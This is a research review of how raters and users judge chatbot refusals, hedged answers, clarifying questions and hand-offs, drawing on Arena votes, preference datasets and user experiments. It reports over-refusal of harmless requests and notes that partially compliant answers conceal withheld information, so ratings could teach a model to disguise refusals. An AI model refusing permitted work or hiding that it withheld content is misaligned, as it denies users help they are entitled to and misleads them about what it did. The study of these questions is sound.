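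Some of these refusals deserved to lose. OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal, and many of those were harmless requests, such as jokes or tips for cheating in a video game. Refusals to unflagged prompts won 7% of the time and lost 55%. When the tool did flag the prompt, refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43%, so they still lost about four times as often as they won. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity to the prompt with a win rate 1.6 points higher. People seem less annoyed by a refusal that addresses the request and gives a reason than by "I can't help with that".

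Many of the losing refusals were also correct. In the pairs where their refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found models rightly declining toxic requests while their rivals often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the rivals. Responses without sexual or intimate descriptions lost 14 points, even after the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal. So Arena voters were partly voting for content they wanted, whether or not either model had refused. The pattern is strong enough that Movva and colleagues could make a reward model much safer by flipping the labels on up to 1,000 of these pairs.

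Their penalty of 31 points implies that refusals win about a third of the time at equal length, a milder result than Pasch's. Their feature was active in 16% of pairs, but only 8.8% contained an explicit refusal, so it probably averages outright refusals with weaker forms of reluctance. The two studies also used different releases of the Arena data.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) measures hedging, asking and refusing on the same scale. For each Arena pair, an AI judge picked the response that showed more of a trait, and the researchers compared its picks with the votes. They calculated each trait's strength, which ranges from −1 to 1, by multiplying the agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which the two responses differed on the trait. The strength was −0.05 for refusing, −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, and −0.03 for ending with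 a follow-up question.

Voters may dislike refusals more than admissions of doubt even when both have the same strength. If only one response refuses in 8% of pairs, a strength of −0.05 means that the refusing response wins about 19% of those pairs. If one response admits more uncertainty than the other in 40% of pairs, the same strength means that the less certain response wins about 44% of them.

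Findeis and colleagues also report a strength of +0.10 for making more confident statements. This may not contradict the finding by Zhou and colleagues that strengtheners don't help, because an AI judge can count a plain statement as confident even without strengtheners. Winning responses also tended to be more factually correct (+0.11) and longer (+0.16), and the strength measure doesn't control for either.

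Developers can lose users as well as votes when their models refuse. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to fit a discrete choice model, which infers what people value from the options they pick. Their model covers both the decision to write a risky prompt and the choice of the best response, given that a language model may refuse. They find that proprietary models give better responses but refuse more often, which lets weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. The fitted model predicts that proprietary models might gain market share if every model had to follow the same moderation policy, though nobody has observed such a change. The results suggest that developers have a commercial reason to make their models refuse less, even if they never train on votes.

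### Disagreement among raters

A single label for each pair hides how much raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgments behind the MultiPref dataset, which had four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, which had three to five. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

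They then read samples of these disagreements to look for causes, and often found more than one. The most common was length, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in the MultiPref sample and 44% in the HelpSteer2 sample. Ambiguous prompts contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a database server and the other displayed a command prompt. As with the football request, a clarifying question could help.

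Annotators seldom disagree over whether to refuse. Only 5% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 4% in HelpSteer2 were between a response that complied and one that refused. Disagreements over how to refuse were more common in MultiPref, where both responses refused in some way in 20% of disagreements. For example, when a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response explained that anybody can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologized and rejected the premise.

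Developers commonly reduce such judgments to the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues argue that this practice and evaluations that always look for a winner are unfair to models with a consistent policy, such as asking whenever a prompt is ambiguous or refusing whenever anybody would consider compliance unsafe. An AI judge they tested declared a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73% of those on which people agreed. Among the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their own model rated most divisive, there were 21 cases where the choice was between complying and refusing, and WildBench's AI judge preferred compliance in all of them. In five of the six cases where a model asked a clarifying question, the judge preferred another response, though six cases are too few to conclude much.

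Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who had rated the same or very similar items more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of these repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% did. One PRISM annotator saw a model answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

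Another annotator scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind at the time. If so, some raters have no fixed opinion of noncommittal answers, and small changes in the task could shift their labels in either direction.

Random inconsistency makes a bias look smaller than it is. If raters prefer plain statements 60 to 40 but choose at random in a fifth of cases, the labels will split 58 to 42. In PluriHarms, however, inconsistency was linked to lower harm ratings. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Unreliable raters could therefore tilt a dataset toward complying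 with dangerous requests. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The annotators were also rating prompts, so it is uncertain whether they would vote against a refusal.

### Whether a single bias fits

These correlations can show what a reward model might learn because, as Movva and colleagues note, a model can pick up a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. They are much weaker evidence about what raters want. The uncertain responses in HH-RLHF may have given worse advice, and more labels of the same kind would not show whether raters disliked the uncertainty or the advice.

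Raters could have a general taste for committed responses even though the signs reverse between datasets. If commitment added 5 points everywhere, and HH-RLHF's raters took 19 points off any response that helps with violence, the result would be the observed loss of 14. But the decisiveness hypothesis is the stronger claim that this taste suppresses every kind of deferring response, and the HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF labels favor refusing dangerous requests, so they would push a model toward refusing them. The PRISM result is harder to explain, because a definitive opinion about religion lost even though it isn't dangerous in the way that help with violence is.

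The labels fit better with the idea that people choose the response that gives them more of what they wanted, though in some datasets a concern about harm limits this. Arena visitors wanted the story they had asked for, and PRISM's raters wanted information about abortion without a verdict. This would also explain why direct, on-topic responses did well everywhere. But "what they wanted" is flexible enough to fit almost any result after the fact.

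The mixed results for hedges make more sense when uncertainty in place of an answer is separated from uncertainty within one. Annotators disfavored the first kind in both HH-RLHF and PRISM. The second kind did better in some datasets: tentative language gained 3 points in PKU-SafeRLHF, and making the advice depend on the person's circumstances gained 1 in Community Alignment. These gains are close to zero, but a general dislike of hedging would have produced losses. Arena is the exception, since its voters also marked down cautious framing and disclaimers in responses that attempted the task. Training on Arena votes should therefore push a model away from both hedges and refusals, while training on HH-RLHF should push it away from hedges and toward refusing dangerous requests.

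## Experiments on how people judge hedged answers

Experiments that change how confident an answer sounds, while keeping everything else as similar as possible, can reveal more than counts of existing labels. The experiments below measured outcomes such as whether people noticed errors, relied on an answer or believed an adviser, but participants never chose between two chatbot responses that differed only in a hedge.

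### Errors in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and varied the tone with hidden instructions. One was to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to sound authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers marked a sample themselves as a standard of comparison. The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error.

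| Tone requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the tones in opposite orders, with crowdworkers finding the fewest errors in assertive responses and the researchers finding the most. If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers flagged more than half as many faulty responses as the researchers did when the text was cautious, but only 9% as many when it was assertive. Asking for simple or complex language made little difference to the crowdworkers' figures (5.1% and 4.4%), so they weren't reacting to just any change of style.

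The researchers' percentages match six faulty responses out of 48 in the cautious condition and 14 out of 57 in the assertive one, numbers small enough that the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing and concede that their own marks aren't strictly unbiased. But chance can't easily explain why crowdworkers found so few errors in assertive text.

Haste may be part of the explanation. The job paid 60p for each pair of responses, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so crowdworkers probably spent less than three minutes on a typical pair, which isn't long to check the facts in two responses. Yet they also missed many places where an assertive response misreported the request, which they could have found by rereading the prompt. They flagged such errors in 2.6% of assertive responses, while the researchers flagged them in 19.3%.

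People's general impression of a response may also affect how factual they think it is. In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that belonged to a different request. These were irrelevant but should have been as factual as any others, and crowdworkers still marked them as less factual. People who had decided that a response was bad apparently expected it to contain errors. They may have marked down cautious text for the same reason.

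Other crowdworkers rated each response for quality, and a third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.68, and cautious responses received the lowest quality scores. This is weak evidence that people dislike hedging. A good response is usually more persuasive than a bad one, so some correlation would appear even if nobody cared about tone. The cautious instruction also raised the share of responses that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and in the paper's first experiment refusing affected quality scores more than any other error.

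Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals when they compared error rates, and their conclusions barely changed when they included them. Even without refusals, the responses differed in more than tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about it and offered to explain ordinary gin instead. Someone who wanted the recipe would rate that response poorly whether or not they disliked expressions of doubt. The experiment is good evidence that a confident tone hides mistakes, but because the responses also differed in content, it can't show how much raters dislike doubt itself.

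### A trivia game with an AI partner

Zhou and colleagues avoided differences in content by hiding the answers. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with the first few words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". For each of 106 questions, people decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on Marvin 89% of the time when the reply expressed certainty, 86% when it was a plain statement and 9.5% when it expressed uncertainty.

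A plain statement sounded almost as sure as an explicit claim of certainty. Mild hedges fell between these and expressions of doubt. People relied on answers beginning with "I believe it's" and "I'm fairly certain it's" 64% of the time, but on those beginning with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" only 4%.

Three more groups of 25 played 50 rounds in which they saw Marvin's full answer, made a decision, and then learned its result. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking up the answer instead scored zero. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero, the same as one who never did.

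For the first group, Marvin used strengtheners with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones. These players made the correct decision 97% of the time. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the answers with strengtheners and about 1% of those with weakeners.

Every hedged answer was wrong in this version, so even a player who liked hedges would have looked up the answer each time. The 1% is therefore not evidence that players disliked hedging. A player who knew nothing about capital cities and got no clues from Marvin's wording could expect to finish with zero points, while one who followed the wording perfectly would finish with 25. The second player would have good reason to prefer a Marvin that hedges, though the game didn't offer that choice.

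For the other two groups, Marvin was badly calibrated in the first 20 rounds and well calibrated in the last 30. One group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners, and the other saw five right answers with weakeners.

| Marvin's early fault | Correct decisions while the fault lasted | Correct decisions afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident | 76% | 86% |
| Not confident enough | 66% | 98% |

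Players soon forgave needless hedging, but false confidence did lasting harm. Players who had met an overconfident Marvin also relied on 9% of hedged answers, all of which were wrong, compared with 3% in the comparison group. If that rate held in the last 30 rounds, it would account for about a third of their mistakes in those rounds. The rest would come from no longer trusting correct answers that Marvin had given confidently.

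Zhou and colleagues also conclude that players trusted the overconfident Marvin too much, because they relied on 81% of the early answers with strengtheners when only 66% were right. The game's scoring doesn't support this conclusion. Relying on an answer that is right two times out of three gains a third of a point on average, so players who couldn't tell which answers were wrong would have done best by relying on all of them. Following Marvin's wording exactly would have led to the correct decision 75% of the time in those rounds, and the players decided correctly 76% of the time.

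The groups were small. Zhou and colleagues also excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably raised the accuracy figures. Still, the difference between 86% and 98% is large, and it suggests that a developer who rewards confident answers may eventually lose users' trust in the correct ones.

### Judging with the right answer on screen

A smaller experiment tested whether hedges affect people's judgment when they can easily tell if an answer is correct. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine annotators judged the same 100 chatbot answers to factual questions, with a reference answer shown beside each one. Three people saw plain versions, three saw versions with added expressions of certainty, and three saw versions with added expressions of doubt. The groups' accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

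Each figure summarizes 300 judgments, so the hedges may have reduced the number of correct verdicts by just one. With so few judgments, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. The annotators agreed somewhat less about hedged answers, with a kappa score of 0.68 compared with 0.79 for plain ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Each version had its own three annotators, so the difference may come from the annotators rather than the hedges. Most of the AI judges in the same study were noticeably harsher on hedged answers.

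This near-perfect indifference is compatible with the results from Hosking and colleagues. Their crowdworkers had to look for the facts, and a confident tone may have persuaded them that the effort was unnecessary. The nine annotators only had to compare two short texts, and they were judging correctness rather than quality. Someone could mark "I'm not sure, but it was Neil Young" as correct and still prefer the same answer without the hedge.

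### Confident advisers and the effect of feedback

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who had estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments.

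The students also thought that the more confident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had made more correct predictions. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic: people assume that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right. On this account, the students liked confidence because they took it as a sign of accuracy. People who reason this way should change their minds when they learn that a confident adviser was wrong.

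Two experiments in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that a mistake damaged a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. According to a summary by the British Psychological Society, people in one of the experiments judged two witnesses to a car accident and initially found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible.

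MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) ran two more experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom people believed. People at first assumed that confidence was a good guide, but once they had evidence about calibration, they favored the witness whose confidence matched their accuracy.

Keeping track of calibration takes mental effort. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a paper on whom preschoolers trust, describes an experiment with two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later believed the second witness. But five- and six-year-olds believed the witness who was always confident, and so did adults who were busy with another demanding task. An annotator hurrying through hundreds of pairs may behave more like the distracted adults,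 though the experiment didn't test this.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, varied confidence, accuracy and feedback, and offered prizes for good answers. In the first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, and they could then revise their answer. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the correct ten-pound range, while inaccurate ones always missed it by two to four ranges. Participants learned the true weight each time.

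With this feedback, sounding confident helped advisers who were right, but people gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident and wrong. In the second study, people got no feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying information about the adviser's past performance.

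That last result suggests why Hosking's crowdworkers might miss errors that a quick search could reveal. People think a confident answer is more likely to be right, and they are also less inclined to check it. If raters behave the same way, giving them a search engine won't remove the advantage of a confident tone, because they will use it least on the answers that sound most certain.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

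Someone unsure of a date can say "I'm not sure, but maybe 1874", which expresses doubt, or "between 1870 and 1880, most likely 1874", which also shows how far off the date might be. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people react differently to these two kinds of statement. Across 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice, forecast an uncertain event, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

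People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they didn't mark advisers down for giving a range, stating a numerical probability or saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that, as an exception, people disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably".

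People can like an adviser without following their advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...?*, measured what people did with the advice. Their 12 studies, ten of them about sports, had 17,615 participants, who could earn a bonus for accurate predictions. In the football studies, people predicted the total score of a game and then saw a statistical model's prediction. Some saw only its best guess, such as 45 points, while others were also told there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

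In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own prediction or the adviser's would count toward the bonus. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, although the difference wasn't always statistically significant. The result didn't depend on whether the advice was good, whether people knew the adviser's record or whether the range covered 75% or 95% of likely outcomes. The best guess was the same with or without a range, so accuracy can't explain the preference for a range.

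People may have followed advice with a range for reasons other than its modesty. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range helps people check their own guess. Someone who predicted 75 points may switch to the model's forecast after seeing that 75 is well outside the model's range. Gaertig and Simmons also point out that an adviser who claims to know exactly what will happen may not seem credible. In earlier research that they cite, people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the numbers came with a 90% range.

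These explanations may not apply to every question people ask a chatbot. Nobody can know the score of a game in advance, so doubt about it doesn't suggest incompetence. But people may take doubt about the name of a country's capital as a sign that the assistant is badly informed, because the answer is already known. The participants in these studies also compared the advice with their own forecasts, while a rater compares one response with another that may sound more certain.

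Verbal hedges are also vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people's use and interpretation of "possible" ranged from a 17% chance to an 89% chance. It also cites evidence that speakers tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words, while listeners prefer numbers. Raters are in the listener's position, so they may mark down "it's possible" because it is too vague. But a precise, wrong probability could mislead people more than a vague phrase. When Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models, some of the models' expressions of uncertainty were badly calibrated, with errors of up to 44%.

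### Which results apply to raters

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments comes from differences in whether people could find out who was right. Hedges made almost no difference when the correct answer was on screen. When people got feedback, they learned to treat hedges as warnings, and false confidence backfired. The evidence that a confident tone helps is strongest where people had no feedback or needed effort to get it.

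Most raters are probably in that last situation. They usually move on to the next pair without learning whether the response they chose was right, so they have little chance to discover that a model's tone is often misleading. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that people's ratings of how assertive a model's explanations sounded were only weakly related to an estimate of the model's internal certainty.

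The idea that people dislike hedging for its own sake has less support. The witness experiments come closest to testing it, because people knew that both witnesses had been wrong. The unconfident witness then became the more credible one, whereas people who simply disliked hesitation should have kept preferring the confident one. But raters care about more than credibility, and someone might find a hedged response tiresome to read while trusting the assistant more for it.

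The wording of a hedge may also matter to raters. If the results from Gaertig and Simmons carry over to chatbots, raters should penalize "I'm not sure, but maybe 1874" more than "between 1870 and 1880, most likely 1874".

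## How users react to refusals, questions and hand-offs

Unlike paid annotators, users want the answer, so a refusal or a question can make them leave, try again or use the eventual answer differently. The studies below cover refusals well, clarifying questions less well, and hand-offs only indirectly.

### Five ways to respond to a doubtful request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the US to play the part of a user. Each person put two requests to each of four chatbots, one with an innocent motive and one with a malicious motive, which produced 3,840 rated responses. Someone asking how to make fire without matches, for example, might be a camper or a criminal who wants to destroy evidence. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance, in five styles:

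- **Direct refusal** declines without giving a reason.
- **Explanation** declines and gives a reason.
- **Redirection** declines but offers related, safer information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the request.

People rated each response on seven-point scales. The table shows how much each style's average rating differed from the average for full compliance.

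| Style | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.68 | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Explanation | −3.08 | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.79 | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.42 | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

All four styles did worse than full compliance, but on every measure the drop for partial compliance was less than half the drop for a direct refusal. People seem to have cared more about how much of the answer they got than about how decisive the wording was. A preference for decisive language can't explain the order, because "I can't answer that" is as decisive as a refusal gets and came last, while partial compliance is vague by design.

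Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, but it was the only style that hid the fact that information was being withheld. People still rated it as slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation. A model trained on such ratings could learn to disguise its refusals. A response that gave the same general information and said that details were left out might do nearly as well, but the study didn't test one.

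Motive made little difference to the ratings. Zheng and colleagues report that people reacted worse to refusals when playing someone malicious, but their regression can't support this. Half the participants saw every malicious request refused and every innocent one answered, and the other half saw the reverse. Motive and response together therefore determine which half a participant was in, so a regression that includes all three has no unique solution. Adding up its coefficients still gives the average ratings, which suggest the opposite. Satisfaction with a direct refusal averaged about 2.4 for malicious motives and 1.7 for innocent ones, far below the averages of about 5.4 and 5.7 for full compliance.

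People who were pretending to want to destroy evidence were still much happier when the chatbot helped, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which requests a model should refuse.

The participants were acting, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in role. The participants also saw only single exchanges, and people in other countries may react differently. The researchers screened every response to make sure it was harmless, so nobody saw a chatbot give dangerous help. This screening may be why the results differ so much from the HH-RLHF labels, which favored refusing violent or illegal requests.

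An earlier experiment also found that bare refusals do worst. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared brief denials with factual, opinionated and diverting ones, in one study of technical limits and another of policy restrictions. People found the brief denials more frustrating than the others, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, whereas in the larger experiment redirection was no more satisfying than an explanation. The difference may come from how the diverting and redirecting replies were worded.

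Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and found that most refusals were explicit and condemned the request on moral grounds. When the models softened a refusal, they mainly provided or offered a safer alternative. Li and colleagues warn that the moral tone may shame or provoke users, though they didn't ask any users. Pasch gives a similar explanation for the votes against ethical refusals on Arena.

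### Whether refused users carry on

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and comply with it in another. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness as a natural experiment on real users. In one log, for instance, GPT-4 Turbo received an identical request for a cartoon plot about hypnosis ten times. It refused nine times and complied once.

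Kireyev measures whether the user sends another message after the model's first response. Refusals are concentrated among risky prompts, and users who send such prompts tend to leave early anyway, so simply comparing refused users with the rest would be misleading. To adjust for this, Kireyev describes each prompt by its meaning, using an embedding model, and by a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool. One statistical model uses this description to predict how likely the user would have been to continue after an answer. Another predicts how likely a refusal was, so that the analysis can give more weight to answered prompts that resemble the refused ones. For Koala-13b, the adjustment reduces the estimated drop in the share of users who continue after a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

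The main assumption is that among prompts that look alike on these measures, which ones the model refuses is random. This would be false if, for example, some prompts contained jailbreak wording (a trick for getting around safety rules) that influenced whether the chatbot refused but wasn't captured by the embedding, and the people who write such prompts were unusually persistent. In six of the cases below, a hidden factor of this kind would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result.

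Kireyev studied 15 models in two public collections of conversations. Some appear in more than one sample, making 19 cases. Of these, 13 had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of those 13, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued the conversation.

| Case | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
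| Vicuna-33b | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o, general sample | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o, sample enriched with risky prompts | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |

In the other six cases, the effect can't be distinguished from zero, but some estimates are more precise than others. For GPT-4.1-mini, the interval runs from −0.7 to +0.3, which rules out any sizable loss. For GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts, it runs from −11.5 to +1.8, so the true loss could be large. The estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is +8.2, with an interval from −5.9 to +22.2.

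Users who continue after a refusal are rarely satisfied. An AI judge sorted 3,046 of their messages and found that, of those with any text, 58% retried or rephrased the refused request and 20% attempted a jailbreak. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages were blank. Sending a blank message made the model write a new response, which often gave users what they wanted. Counting all this as continued engagement makes refusals look less damaging than they are. However, a user who starts again in a new conversation is counted as having left. In the largest case, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once, so many of the users counted as leaving may have come back. Kireyev therefore doesn't claim to measure whether people abandon a product.

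A user leaving can also be the best outcome, for example when someone asks for help threatening a neighbor and gives up after a refusal.

These losses look small compared with those in the Arena votes, where ethical refusals almost never beat a normal answer. Votes and continued use are different measures, but a gap makes sense because Arena voters often see the refusal next to exactly what they asked for, while ordinary users see only the refusal. Pairwise votes may exaggerate how much refusals bother people in normal use.

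The wording or length of a refusal may also matter. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, the penalty was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the model may give short and long refusals to different kinds of prompts.

The estimates cover only English prompts with at least a slight risk score, from users of free research sites. The newest model dates from April 2025, so the estimates can't show how users react to current models. The loss shrank across the three GPT-4 versions, but the intervals overlap and the users also changed, so the refusals may not have improved.

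### When a clarifying question is welcome

Users can like clarifying questions when they also see the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Chengbo Zheng, Yujie Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as choosing a smart lock. For half of the people, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. They were more satisfied than the other half, averaging 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.9, and felt better understood. Only 17% found the questions an effort to answer.

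The questions were unusually good. The researchers generated three candidates for each topic and kept the best, and people could answer by choosing one of two options. Their recommendations followed their answers, while the other group's were based on randomly chosen preferences. The extra satisfaction may have come from recommendations that fit people's preferences better, which is the purpose of a clarifying question, or from feeling consulted.

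Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when the task required it to be in place within one. People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations, 55 seconds on average compared with 81, and accepted more of them unchanged.

| | Accepted correct recommendations | Accepted faulty recommendations |
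|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% |
| Two questions | 76% | 52% |

The gap between the columns is 22 points without questions and 24 with them, so people remained about as good at telling correct recommendations from faulty ones, but they accepted more of both. Whether that is harmful depends on how often the assistant is right. Suppose that accepting a correct recommendation saves the user one unit of effort and accepting a faulty one adds $L$ units. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the extra acceptance does more good than harm as long as $L$ is below about 10. If it is right one time in three, as in the experiment, $L$ would have to be below about 0.6.

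People were also more likely to accept a fault when it concerned something the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it didn't (43%). Someone who had said they wanted to install the lock themselves, and then saw the recommendation reflect that choice, may have felt that installation was settled.

Waiting for an answer is harder when people are asking about their own symptoms. For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues at Google interviewed ten people who had tried two assistants, one that answered immediately and one that asked between four and ten questions first. The interviewees valued being asked questions, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a later experiment, 130 people used both an assistant trained to ask questions and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They preferred the assistant trained to ask questions for its helpfulness,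 tailoring and efficiency.

But the assistant in that experiment showed its best answer so far in one column while asking questions in another, so people didn't have to wait for an answer. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer a question to an answer, but it does suggest that a model can sometimes give both. If a user asks who won the football, the model could give the soccer result and add, "Or did you mean American football?" This would be a worse idea if the user asked for a child's paracetamol dose without giving the child's age.

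*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, points out that people using a search engine can also skip a question on the results page and go straight to the links, while a spoken assistant has to decide at each step whether to ask or answer. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020), Zamani and colleagues studied which questions people chose to answer on such a page. People rarely clicked on generic questions, such as what they would like to know about a topic, but clicked far more often on specific ones, such as "Who are you shopping for?"

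People were about half as likely to use a clarifying question when their query had several meanings as when it had several aspects, perhaps because one meaning usually dominates and the top results already cover it. In the football example, most soccer fans would skip the question. In sessions where people did use a question, signs of dissatisfaction, such as quickly rewording the search, were 16.6% less common than on the search engine overall. Zamani and colleagues caution that this isn't a fair comparison, since many searches never triggered a question.

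*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) also links satisfaction to the content of the question, finding that longer questions and questions about a particular aspect of the search tend to be more useful. *Is That Clear?* reviews earlier research which found that good questions improve searches and poor ones make them less successful. These findings fit the hint in HH-RLHF that raters like targeted questions but not a generic "tell me more".

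None of these experiments varied only the number of questions, so they can't show when people lose patience. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a model should stop asking, and finds that models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in how efficiently they reach it. However, its users are simulated, and the researchers set the penalties for each extra word and redundant question themselves. The benchmark can therefore identify a model that asks pointless questions, but not how much those questions would annoy people.

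### What is known about hand-offs

There is much less evidence on hand-offs. None of these studies offered users a hand-off to a person or compared one with a direct answer in a preference pair, so any prediction has to rely on reactions to other responses. People minded refusals less when they also got something useful, and some health users accepted a delay to get a better answer. Both results suggest that people might accept a hand-off that is quick and gets them useful help, but waiting hours for a pharmacist is very different from answering a few questions in a chat.

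Customer service research offers some indirect evidence about when to hand over to a person. Kireyev cites research by Li, Yeh and colleagues (2020) on a banking chatbot, in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. Handing over only after the fourth failure would therefore have been too late for nine in ten of the customers who left. These figures don't show that an earlier hand-off would have kept them, or how many failures the remaining customers put up with.

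Hand-offs are also harder to study than questions. If an assistant asks a child's age, a researcher can supply it and let the model finish the conversation, but if the assistant passes the case to a pharmacist, the researcher needs a pharmacist, or a convincing imitation of one, to write the next message. People's reactions will depend on how long they wait and how good the reply is, neither of which the model controls, so the same hand-off could be excellent at a well-staffed pharmacy and useless at one where nobody is on duty.

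Kireyev suggests applying the natural experiment to other features that vary at random between responses, such as hedging. For hand-offs, the experiment would have to measure a different outcome, because a successful hand-off may end the conversation with the model. A better measure would be whether the person's problem was solved.

### How much weight to give impatience

Users have good reasons to resent some refusals, questions and hand-offs. Their time matters, and they often know that a request is innocent when the model lacks that information, as with many of the requests refused on Arena. An assistant's caution also can't protect people who stop using it, and a frustrated user may switch to a less careful model. A developer who dismissed every complaint as shortsighted couldn't tell when the assistant had become tiresome.

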